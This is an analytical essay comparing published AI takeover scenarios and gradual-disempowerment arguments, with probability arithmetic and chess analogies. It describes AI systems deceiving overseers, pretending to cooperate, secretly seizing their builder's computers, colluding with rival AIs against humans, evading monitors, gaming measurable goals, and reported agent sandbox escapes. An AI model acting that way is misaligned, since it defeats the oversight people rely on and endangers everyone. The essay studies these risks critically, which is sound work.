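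In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 tells the American military in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's AI tells the Chinese government the same about America. The two systems have secretly agreed to support each other against humans. Both governments open special economic zones where AI plans the factories and human workers follow its instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. Even without trade, the zones' economy would double in about a year. Davidson estimates the same doubling time for the period just after AGI. According to the scenario's summary, the AI releases a biological weapon once it has enough robots, and everyone dies.

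A hostile system would need human industry only until it had a replacement for human labour. In this scenario, people build robots to replace their own labour, for military and commercial reasons, before the system attacks. Any estimate of how many robots would be enough is a guess. If yearly output went from 12 million to 24 million and then 48 million, the zones would have made 84 million robots in three years, about half the number of workers in the United States.

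AI 2027 deliberately leaves out superhuman persuasion. It says a superintelligent system might be able to talk anyone into anything, but claims the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is believable for the early steps, since officials already want what Agent-5 is offering. It is harder to believe for the later ones, because a typical lobbyist could not hide a plan to kill everyone while advising most of the senior people in a government. In the story, the monitoring fails because two of the models watching Agent-5 are obsolete and the third is Agent-4. So the takeover depends less on persuasion than on the company having no trustworthy system as clever as Agent-5 to watch it.

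In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain returns to models whose written reasoning people can check, and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. The committee then holds power over humanity's future. It uses that power mostly well, but this is still a takeover. OpenBrain therefore builds the AI behind the takeover in both endings, though in this one people take over instead of the AI.

### The forecast after a year

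*AI 2027*'s authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and they did not claim that all this would happen on schedule. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they had tried to make the scenario as plausible as that level of detail allowed. They also warned that everything after 2026 was much less well grounded than what came before, because from then on AI would be changing the pace of its own development.

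Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted for 2025. Depending on how one combines the categories, the figure ranges from 58% to 66%. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the project considers that a worse measure.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. The authors expect it to be later still, because they think growth in training compute and in the number of researchers will slow down.

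Commenting on the grading, AI Futures Project also conceded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The error matters because the scenario's events in 2027 all depend on how much AI speeds up research.

A score of 65% is respectable for a forecast with so many numbers, and it is a good reason to take the authors' view of chips, money and benchmark scores seriously. The score does not cover the committee vote, the deal between the two AI systems or the robot factories, because the scenario set them at later dates. Those are the steps that critics say takeover stories leave out.

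### OpenEye's U3

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) names the builder OpenEye. OpenEye's model, U3, improves by repeatedly training itself and soon does the company's research. Some people worry about U3's goals and about not being able to follow its thinking, but the worries change little because the company is competing with other companies and the country with other countries. U3 pretends to cooperate, becomes superintelligent, and secretly gains control of the OpenEye computers it runs on.

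Competition makes the humans less cautious here, as it does in *AI 2027*, but U3 starts by taking over its builder's own machines, whereas Agent-5 gets most of its power from officials who trust it. A system that controlled its builder's alarms could silence them, but it would first have to gain that control without setting one off. OpenAI's agents failed to do that in July 2026.

Clymer's story begins in early 2025 and covers about two years. Those two years are nearly over, and developers can still shut down their systems once they understand what the systems are doing. This is evidence against his dates, but much weaker evidence against the sequence of events.

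### Galvanic's Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable. Sable remembers what it learns from one task to the next, and works better the more machines it runs on. In its notes on how its own retelling differs from the book, AI in Context says it left out the long-term memory because this made the plot simpler and because more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

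In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they gave the company AI supervisors and honeypots (staged temptations meant to expose a disloyal system) so that readers would not attribute Sable's success to the authors' cynicism. They expect the most reckless real companies to do worse. On another page, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they write that the story's point of no return is, in a sense, when Galvanic sees warning signs and carries on. The owners in the other two stories also have a chance to stop and don't take it.

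*Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* explains why Sable has no equal. Its best guess is that somewhere between today's models and superintelligence lies a threshold like the one that separates humans from chimpanzees, and that one system will cross it first. It compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average and explodes if each produces 1.02. If both reactions start with 1,000 neutrons, then after 500 generations the first has probably run out of neutrons, while the second has about 20 million. Two AI systems with nearly equal test scores might differ as much in what they could go on to do.

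The analogy shows how a small lead could become decisive, but it is not evidence that AI has such a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AlphaGo and ChatGPT had almost no rivals when they appeared, but competitors caught up with both, and neither gave its owner power over anyone in the meantime. They add that a single superior system also made the story easier to write, and that their argument would hold without one.

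*Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* calls the story's version of the expansion especially slow and comprehensible. It says Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to the events of chapter 9. On this account, the pages in between are there to help readers imagine what happens, but those pages matter most to a reader who doubts takeover stories because they skip steps.

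They do accept that some steps could become harder. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* mentions two changes that would obstruct Sable: a legal duty for laboratories that make DNA to check that an order isn't dangerous, and far better security across the internet. They hope for such changes but don't assume that governments will use extra time to make them.

### What critics of the Sable story attack

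Hardly anyone complains that Galvanic is fictional. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, writes that the book is full of "premises that aren’t fully explained". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that a reader who expects evidence gets theoretical arguments, parables and analogies, with a third of the book devoted to Sable. This criticism is fair if the story is supposed to prove the claim in the book's title. If the story only illustrates an argument made elsewhere in the book, it needs less evidence, but it also can't add much support to that argument.

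A comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, makes a more specific criticism. The commenter says that Sable gains both the ability and the desire to escape overnight, and can then take over the world within months. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs this sudden change, though they think it doesn't. If AI systems became dangerous gradually, their makers could test safety methods on weaker ones and learn from the failures. The claim that present methods *will* fail depends on those lessons being useless for superintelligence. Without a sudden change, the commenter says, the book shows only that the methods might fail.

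I find this the most damaging objection to Sable's story, because it concerns a step that the book's certainty depends on. The clumsy sandbox escapes of 2026 fit the gradual picture somewhat better, but OpenAI had missed earlier signs, so companies won't necessarily learn from danger that develops gradually.

### When the taker is a person

The three stories have to explain why a machine would want power and how it could get people to obey. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts with people who already have ambition and authority. It considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup. Unlike AI takeovers, coups have happened many times, and the paper counts over 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010.

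Coups are rare in mature democracies, and Davidson and his co-authors attribute this to a plotter's need for other people's cooperation. A general can't seize a capital unless soldiers follow him, and soldiers usually stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Even a dictator needs officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, strike or talk to a journalist. Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways advanced AI could remove this check.

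**Loyal workforces.** A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey him alone. He might ask for them without planning a coup. A head of state is often also commander-in-chief, so it sounds reasonable that military robots should follow his orders, and a company's managers may argue that ethical limits on an AI engineer would slow its work. This becomes a problem when an order conflicts with a legal duty and nobody has specified which comes first. In a war or an emergency, people would have less time to notice the problem.

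**Secret loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while working for one person. Building this into a major model unnoticed would be very hard today, because many employees would have to be involved. But if AI systems did the development work, a chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would do the same to the one after it. Eventually an army might buy robots designed by such systems, and its inspectors would have to detect a hidden loyalty that was introduced years earlier in a different product.

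A few people might have exclusive access to AI that was far better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Rising costs and faster research could reduce the number of leading projects, and a government might merge them. Within a project, security rules would keep most employees from using the best systems, but a chief executive or president could demand an exemption. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that by 2030 a project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a human expert, each working five times as many hours as a person.

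That estimate assumes AI that uses computing power as efficiently as a human brain. OpenBrain in September 2027 runs 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed, equivalent to about 15 million people thinking at normal speed. Reaching the larger figure would therefore require huge further gains in efficiency or hardware, though a plotter might succeed with far less.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why replacing soldiers matters. Suppose a coup needs five commanders, and each has a 30% chance of obeying an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that all five obey is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If the five units are robots running the same model, they will probably all make the same decision, and the chance is close to 30%. Real commanders watch one another, and coups often succeed because they look inevitable, so 0.2% is too low for humans. But the comparison still explains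 why the authors want armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers. If the robots ran three different models that decided independently, the chance that all three obeyed would be 2.7%.

The three factors can also work together. In one of the report's invented examples, Nathan Reeves runs a single American government project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later he fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has all future systems made secretly loyal to him, including those that design the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots. Each step gives him a reason to take the next, though he never sets out to build an AI to take over the world.

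### Objections to the coup argument

Armed forces are cautious and might never let machines fight without human control. Forethought agrees that they are cautious but expects competition between states to overcome this. It adds that a plotter wouldn't need the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest didn't intervene. A small automated force could therefore be dangerous if human soldiers couldn't or wouldn't fight it.

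Inspectors might also find a secret loyalty before an army bought the system. The authors accept that detection methods will improve, but worry that inspectors will have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting and may not get to see the training data or the inside of the model. A plotter who tried to hack an army's robots instead would have to break into many at once. That seems less far-fetched if one company's AI designed most of them, since they might share weaknesses.

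Building a private army in secret looks much harder. The authors argue that AI and robots could do all the design and manufacturing, leaving no workers to raise the alarm. But in their example the company has already raised trillions of dollars and built a vast base of factories and robots, which would be impossible to miss. Only the last step, switching the factories to making drones, is secret. A government would have had years, or at least months, to ask what the factories were for.

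Finally, a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could presumably cancel the safeguards against it. The authors reply that he couldn't cancel all of them alone, since a government can't rewrite an AI company's terms of service, and removing others would alarm powerful people. They also think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, and that safeguards could prevent such opportunities. This reply is persuasive about opportunists, but less so about a patient leader who gets the rules changed one at a time, as elected leaders have done without AI.

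Another difficulty is that a plotter needs AI systems that obey him, and in 2026 OpenAI could not keep its own agents inside a test. Davidson and his co-authors reply that if the systems were only pretending to be loyal, the coup might succeed for a while, until they took power from the plotter.

### The four answers compared

In the table, "figure" means that the authors give a number as an estimate of what could happen. "Narrated" means that they describe what could happen in a story or in general terms, and "absent" means that they don't commit to a particular answer.

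| | *AI 2027* | Clymer | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Taker** | Agent-5, or a committee | U3 | Sable | A company head, head of state or officer |
| **Builder** | Figure: OpenBrain, with 20% of world compute | Narrated: OpenEye | Narrated: Galvanic | Absent: any leading project, private or public |
| **Lead** | Figure: 3–9 months over competitors, 2–3 over DeepCent in late 2027 | Narrated: U3 speeds up OpenEye's research | Narrated: Sable crosses a threshold first | Absent: a long lead raises the risk but is not essential |
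| **Freedom from interference** | Narrated: a committee votes to continue | Narrated: competition outweighs the warnings | Narrated: Galvanic ignores warning signs | Narrated: AI replaces the people who could refuse |
| **Resources** | Figure: a million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Narrated: OpenEye's own computers | Narrated: more machines make Sable more capable | Figure: 1–10 billion AI workers by 2030 |
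| **Route** | Narrated: advice, military use, factories, then a biological weapon | Narrated: secret control of OpenEye's systems comes first | Narrated: escape, then expansion | Narrated: robot forces, hacking or a conventional coup |

The figures are all in the rows for the builder, the lead and the resources, where forecasters can extend existing trends. Even the most carefully quantified scenario therefore has numbers only for the steps that critics find easiest to accept. No scenario gives a number for the route or for the chance that people fail to interfere. This may be unavoidable, because there are no past AI takeovers to extrapolate from.

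### Invented companies and real offices

Using an invented name is reasonable and courteous. A story in which a real chief executive ignored warnings and killed everyone would risk a lawsuit, and readers would argue about him instead of the plot. Someone who objects only that takeover stories are vague has little reason to mind an invented name, as long as the story describes what the company has and does.

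The use of an invented company should bother readers more if they think no real company could play OpenBrain's part, because an author can give an invented company the best features of several real ones. OpenBrain's spending is realistic, but its lead of 3 to 9 months is less so. Only the longest lead between real developers' releases in 2025 and 2026 reached 3 months, though a company that kept its models to itself for longer might have a longer lead.

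There is much less to check about OpenEye and Galvanic. Either could be any of the five large American developers without much change to the plot. That makes them hard to dismiss as unrealistic companies, so each story's plausibility depends entirely on what the company's AI, U3 or Sable, can do.

Davidson and his co-authors avoid the problem by naming the offices held by people who might seize power. Every frontier developer has a chief executive and every state has a leader, and nobody doubts that such people sometimes want more power than the law gives them. This is the best of the four answers to the question of who would do it. The argument is weaker on how a coup in one country would lead to control of the world. It relies on very rapid AI progress giving that country extreme dominance over all the others, which faces the obstacles to economic dominance that Davidson himself described,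 as well as other countries' nuclear weapons.

The scenarios in all four works also require AI far more capable than anything available in late 2026, so having several routes to takeover raises its probability less than it seems to. If there were a 10% chance of such AI by some date, the chance of any of these scenarios coming true by then would be at most 10%, however many scenarios people wrote.

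## Whether a takeover needs a single builder

In most scenarios that name a builder, one company gets ahead and one system or person ends up in control. Other writers instead expect many companies to build AI and nearly every organisation to use it. They argue that people could lose control to all these systems together, even if no builder had a decisive lead. If they are right, the missing-actor objection is wrong to assume that a takeover needs a single builder.

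### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano doubted that one company could outgrow everyone else. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described in two parts what he expected to go wrong instead.

One part is about goals that are easy to measure. A police force can count reported crimes much more easily than it can prevent crime. Suppose a city has 100 burglaries a month and victims report 60 of them. One policy prevents ten burglaries, so reports fall to 54. Another makes reporting so tiresome that only half the victims do it, so reports fall to 50. An AI system that learns by trial and error to reduce the number of reports will choose the second policy, even though it prevents no burglaries.

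For a while people notice such failures and pick better measures. Christiano expects the economy to become too complicated for people to do this alone, so they use AI to fix the measures too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Companies profit by manipulating customers, and advisers persuade investors that their money is changing the world when it isn't. People do get richer for some time, so even well-informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a time when everyone agrees that something is.

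The other part is about AI systems that seek influence. Training tries many variations of a model and keeps those that perform well. A system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well, because people will then use it more. It has the same reason to behave well in tests, so testing for good behaviour may not remove it. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

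For years these systems would be useful and look harmless. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack would make a few of them fail, and the failures would spread. Many systems would stop cooperating at about the same time, because human institutions could no longer recover and the systems would gain nothing by pleasing them. It could also happen quietly, with an automated army ignoring its generals' orders.

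In an interview on AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this kind of delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. He said that by the time people wanted to undo it, almost everybody doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would oppose them.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch had already listed economic displacement among the social conditions that could make AI dangerous, in a 2020 report with David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) he turned the idea into a set of stories. The main one goes like this:

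1. Researchers publish a new algorithm, and competing companies use it to sell software that does managers' work.
2. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so most of them do.
3. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade mainly with one another, until together they can run without anything from outside.
4. They sell people cheap goods in great quantities. Regulators can't follow what they are doing, and courts see no harm to consumers.
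5. People eventually realise that the companies' aims don't include human survival, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them.
6. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate successfully instead of falling behind, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that keeps going when somebody disturbs it and doesn't depend on who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

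Critch directly answers the demand to name a builder by saying that any of several companies could fill the role. But he wrote every version of his story, so their shared ending doesn't show that real events would end that way too. His argument works only if competitive pressure is stronger than everything that opposes it.

He also wrote a fast version, in which software organisations with no human managers take over the economy in about two years. In its last stage, each factory makes five copies of itself a day. At that rate, one factory becomes more than a million in eight days if none shuts down. Davidson generously assumed a doubling every month for a company trying to outgrow the world, so the fast version needs much better machines than the slow one.

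### States and companies that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why economies and governments serve people. They think deliberate action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, is part of the reason, but the larger part is that these institutions can't work without people. Wages make up about 60% of American output and consumer spending about 70%, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have needed living believers, which has limited the damage they could do.

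AI that can do the work people do now removes the need for them, and companies, states and individuals each have their own reason to adopt it. Companies that insist on human approval lose to faster ones. States fear falling behind other states. Individuals find AI companions more patient than their friends. As people lose their income, they also lose political influence, and companies can spend the money they save on wages to lobby for more automation.

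Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now but no longer control the direction of the economy or the government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI-run businesses can pay more. In a simplified model in their paper, based on earlier simulations by economists, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. If that is right, workers would have little reason to protest while they still had the power to do so.

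The drift could begin before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If the AI changes the values expressed in such a team's work, and the team beats people working alone, important work can move away from human values while humans still take part in it.

| Account | Who builds the AI | Who ends up in control | Who intends it |
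|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, measurable goals | Many companies | Nobody in particular | Nobody |
| Christiano, influence-seekers | Many companies | AI systems that sought influence | The systems, but not their builders |
| Critch | Competing companies, later automated ones | A network of automated companies | Nobody |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Many companies, with states and customers paying | AI-run companies and governments | Nobody has to |

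*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. Whether all of this counts as takeover is debatable, because in the story about measurable goals, people lose control but it is hard to say who gains it. Sienicki and Sienicki would call this loss permanent disempowerment only if people could no longer realistically recover their influence.

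These accounts avoid much of the missing-actor objection because they need no single builder and no decisive lead. LeCun's argument that AI breakthroughs spread quickly counts against a lone winner, but it supports these accounts because it puts capable AI in everybody's hands. The systems also receive money and machinery through ordinary business. However, rival systems would have to push in the same direction, and owners, voters and governments would have to let them.

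### Whether rival systems would check one another

If a company's AI starts stealing from customers, competitors with their own AI have strong reasons to expose the theft. Adding builders therefore also adds potential informers.

Christiano replies that the systems don't need to conspire. If many of them seek influence, they can all stop cooperating in the same crisis because each sees that its situation has changed. He also expects people to use AI to catch misbehaving AI, but the policing AI may come to seek influence too. Rivals can also make deals. In Critch's fast story, three of the automated organisations divide the Earth between them to avoid a war, and in *AI 2027* the American and Chinese systems agree to support each other against humans.

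There may also be fewer independent systems than there are companies using AI. Thousands of businesses could buy their models from the same five American developers. Models from different developers can also pick up each other's behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1. The harm was slight, but the case shows how rival systems could develop the same fault without communicating.

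The Hugging Face attack is the best recent evidence of AI systems acting together. It makes cooperation between copies of similar models quite believable, but all the agents came from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence about whether Google's systems would help OpenAI's or report them.

### What happens to the shareholders

Christiano was not convinced by the production web. In the discussion of Critch's post, he asked why the owners of the automated companies end up with nothing. If each company's AI chief executive wanted what its board wanted, it would automate and reinvest as hard as its rivals, but it would still pay the owners when they asked. It would also warn them if the whole economy was heading for disaster.

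Critch answered that boards would gradually give up the regular meetings at which they corrected the AI, because the meetings slowed the company down. Each board would want all the others to keep their meetings too, but none could risk being the only one to do so. Christiano replied that if a system drifts away from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking, it is misaligned in the most ordinary sense. He saw Critch's story as mainly about builders failing to make their own systems trustworthy.

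Carl Shulman sided with Christiano, arguing that honest AI advisers would warn heads of government that they and everyone else were about to die, and that a handful of governments are strong enough to force a slowdown. He thought reasonably good methods for making each system serve its own user would remove most of the risk. Critch still put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually losing control of AI this century by competing with each other, until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance on a takeover by a single power.

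They disagree mainly about whether owners who know about the danger could agree to stop. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training without waiting for their rivals, which is evidence against Critch's view. But a company gives up much less by pausing training for a few weeks than by abandoning automation for good.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025) extends Christiano's complaint to the whole idea of gradual disempowerment, arguing that the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few humans in power. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* disagreed, at least if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and approves of. If the criticism is right, these accounts still involve a system or person that seizes power, and the question of who that would be remains.

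### Whether property and law would last

People who lost their jobs could still live on shares in AI companies or on taxes that the companies paid. Christiano thought competition would wear such owners down very slowly. He considered an owner who reinvests 95% of income while everyone else reinvests 99%, and estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the percentage reinvested, the loss is even smaller. The owner's wealth grows by a factor of

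10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900,

so the share falls by about 31%. An owner who reinvested only 50% would do much worse, becoming about 105 times as rich but keeping only about 1% of the original share.

The calculation assumes that somebody keeps enforcing the owners' claims. David Duvenaud, another co-author of the paper, doubted this in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He imagined a small group of "legacy humans" who legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, but who produce nothing and don't make the decisions. He pointed out that kings once owned everything too, and became figureheads. He conceded that people might keep their property, partly because keeping them alive would be very cheap.

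Some critics expect the law to restrain AI systems. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* thought that societies would use AI to police lying by other AI, and would not give AI systems strong property rights before they were confident of the systems' values. One reply was that a government might cut funding for this policing if it slowed growth, and that an AI can have great influence through assets that a human owns in name only.

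*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes organising AI agents into a kind of company, the "A-corp", whose human owner would not want an AI to spend the company's assets on its own aims. This protects owners who pay attention, but the proposal leaves other kinds of disempowerment to politics. The law could also help AIs gain control. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that systems with their own goals might campaign for the right to own property, sign contracts and go to court.

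### Whether voters and governments would correct the drift

Gradual change gives people time to object, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the gradual scenarios leave this out. He complains that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. New technology has often provoked revolt. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. The people now losing work to AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

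These examples show that people resist, but not that resistance works. Jedlička himself says the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also expects AI to create a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and income depend on it and who would also vote. Christiano foresaw popular movements for reform but expected them to be badly aimed, because people would sense that something was wrong without understanding what.

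Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy in one area can do damage in another. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, it no longer needs money from its citizens, who now rely on its support. They compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI soon, while governments still have a reason to care about citizens. But such a tax would make the state more dependent on AI for its income. The paper also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia is better used as an example of people living comfortably with little say over their government, so the comparison supports relative disempowerment more than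 absolute disempowerment.

Jedlička's best point may be that countries differ. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the country's companies. For disempowerment to be global and permanent, it would have to happen in every major power. Christiano replies, as do Kulveit and his colleagues, that a country that held back would fall behind the others economically and militarily.

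How fast the country would fall behind depends on how much human control slows its growth. If its rivals grow by 30% a year and keeping people in charge reduces the country's growth rate by a tenth, its economy would take about 30 years to shrink to half its former size relative to theirs. If the growth rate is halved, that would take less than six years. Christiano believes that preserving human values means giving up extremely little, while Critch believes that small advantages for those who ignore them would add up. Neither can measure the effect, because no economy is run mostly by AI.

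## Whether a warning needs a detailed story

Defenders of takeover stories reply that anyone can predict losing to a much stronger opponent without predicting the opponent's moves. If this is also true of AI, a warning could be sound without naming a builder or describing a route to takeover.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The usual example is chess. Magnus Carlsen has had a rating of 2,853, and a casual player might have 1,100. The rating system turns the gap into a forecast. If the weaker player is *d* points behind, then

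expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The casual player should expect about one point in 24,000 games. She can't say how Carlsen will beat her, since she would have to be as good as he is to foresee his moves, but it would be silly for her to feel safe for that reason. Carlsen in turn should expect to score about 1.8% against Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3,549. These forecasts are crude for such large gaps, but nobody doubts who would win.

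Nielsen thinks a superintelligence would be unpredictable in the same way. It might do something decisive that people can't foresee, because it is by definition far cleverer than they are. It wouldn't have to be perfect. According to a discussion of *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, Stockfish still misjudges some positions that people judge correctly, but it beats everyone anyway.

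The forecast about Carlsen works because both players know the rules, start with equal pieces and have played many rated games. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable about a small-town chess player called Mr Humman, shows how easily a record can settle an argument. Humman puts his chance of beating a newcomer, Mr Assi, at 40%. A young woman offers him odds of three to one. If he believed his own figure, the Kelly criterion (a formula for how much to stake) would tell him to bet

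0.4 − 0.6/3 = 20%

of everything he has. He won't bet even a hundred dollars, and Assi goes on to beat all the local players he faces. Nobody can arrange a similar series of games between an AI system and a government. Researchers can only test separate skills, such as hacking a practice network or persuading donors.

The starting position is a bigger problem. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program with a strength of about 3,500, is superhuman only when both sides start equal. One pawn is worth about 200 rating points. At that rate, AlphaZero's advantage over Carlsen is a little over three pawns, and it would lose most of that by starting without a knight, which players usually value at three. The conversion is rough, but an AI system attempting a takeover would start with a much worse handicap, since it would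 have no army, police force, land or legal authority. The two sides disagree about how much intelligence it would take to make up for this, and chess ratings can't settle that question.

A losing chess player also has to keep playing, but commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an experiment with handicaps, pointed out that someone losing a real conflict could turn the board over. For example, a government that discovered a rogue system early could cut off the electricity or fire a missile at the servers.

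Finally, a chess player knows that she has an opponent who is trying to win. According to Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use Stockfish to explain what they mean by a machine "wanting" something, since it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. But programmers built Stockfish to win at chess, whereas people dispute whether an AI company's training would produce a system that wanted to rule. Chess ratings don't help answer the missing-actor objection, which is about who would build such an opponent at all.

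The chess reply shows that nobody should have to predict a superior opponent's exact moves, but someone telling a takeover story still has to give an outline. Experts can understand most of AlphaZero's moves once they see them, and the program lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish.

### Many ways to lose

Another defence is that AI could go wrong in so many ways that it hardly matters which one a story describes. Such a claim is disjunctive, meaning it comes true if any one of several things happens, while a conjunctive claim comes true only if all of them happen. The percentages below are illustrations, except for Soares's own estimate.

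If a takeover needs five independent steps and each has a 50% chance, the total chance is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

If there are ten independent routes to takeover and each has a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

The same event can seem very unlikely or fairly likely depending on whether a writer lists the steps it requires or the different ways it could happen.

Nate Soares argues that surviving AI requires many things to all go right, and that failure at any one of them could bring ruin. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within the lifetimes of people now alive at more than 90%. He thinks at least one leading organisation needs enough time to make its system safe, which probably requires either several years without a rival or rivals who are all very cautious. He also thinks researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it,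 managers must distinguish real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody must leak the technology.

LeCun and Hanson expect competition to stop any one builder from getting far ahead, and they find this reassuring. But Soares sees several competing builders as one of the ways to fail, because none of them would have time to be careful.

He admits that his requirements are correlated, since a civilisation competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. The effect can be large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet three requirements for certain, and that otherwise each has an independent 30% chance. Each requirement then has a 44% chance overall. Multiplying three of these as if they were independent gives 9%, but the true chance of meeting all three is

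0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³ ≈ 22%.

Adding more requirements cannot bring the probability below 20%. Soares accepts that his own model also has a floor, set by the chance that he is wrong about human competence, but he thinks that chance is small.

One reader noticed that Soares's list relied on an unstated premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity if it tried. A defender replied that human intelligence is very poor compared with what is possible. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which needed about 72 hours of practice against itself to surpass what people had learned about Go in 2,500 years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, also gives several alternative grounds for this premise in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). It argues that AI able to do science and engineering would have many advantages over people, including speed and mathematical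 ability, and that any one of several would be enough to outperform them quickly. But an AI that outperformed people at science would still need to do more to rule them, and Go is an imperfect comparison because, like chess, it starts both players on equal terms.

### Why more routes do not supply a builder

Suppose all ten routes need a capable builder that nobody stops, and there is a 20% chance that one will exist. If each route still has a 3% chance of working once there is such a builder, the total chance of takeover is

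0.2 × 26% ≈ 5%.

With a hundred routes, the probability of takeover would be about 19%, and adding more could never raise it above 20%, the chance that there is a builder. Raising that chance from 20% to 40% would increase the probability of takeover as much as adding fourteen routes to the original ten. A critic who thinks that no company or state could be the builder can therefore accept every route on a defender's list and still give takeover a very low probability.

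A defender could answer that there are also many possible builders. If five companies each had an independent 20% chance of becoming a capable, unchecked builder, the chance that at least one did would be 67%. But the chances aren't independent, because all five companies use similar methods. If those methods can't produce a dangerous enough system, all five will fail.

Critics can also misuse this arithmetic. Soares has warned against the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look nearly impossible by dividing it into many stages and giving each a middling chance. If the first of five steps has a 50% chance, and each success gives the next step an 80% chance, the chance of completing all five is about 20%. Giving every step a 50% chance would put it at about 3%. A company that had already gained a huge lead would probably find the later steps easier, so a critic who judges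 each step separately will underestimate the total chance.

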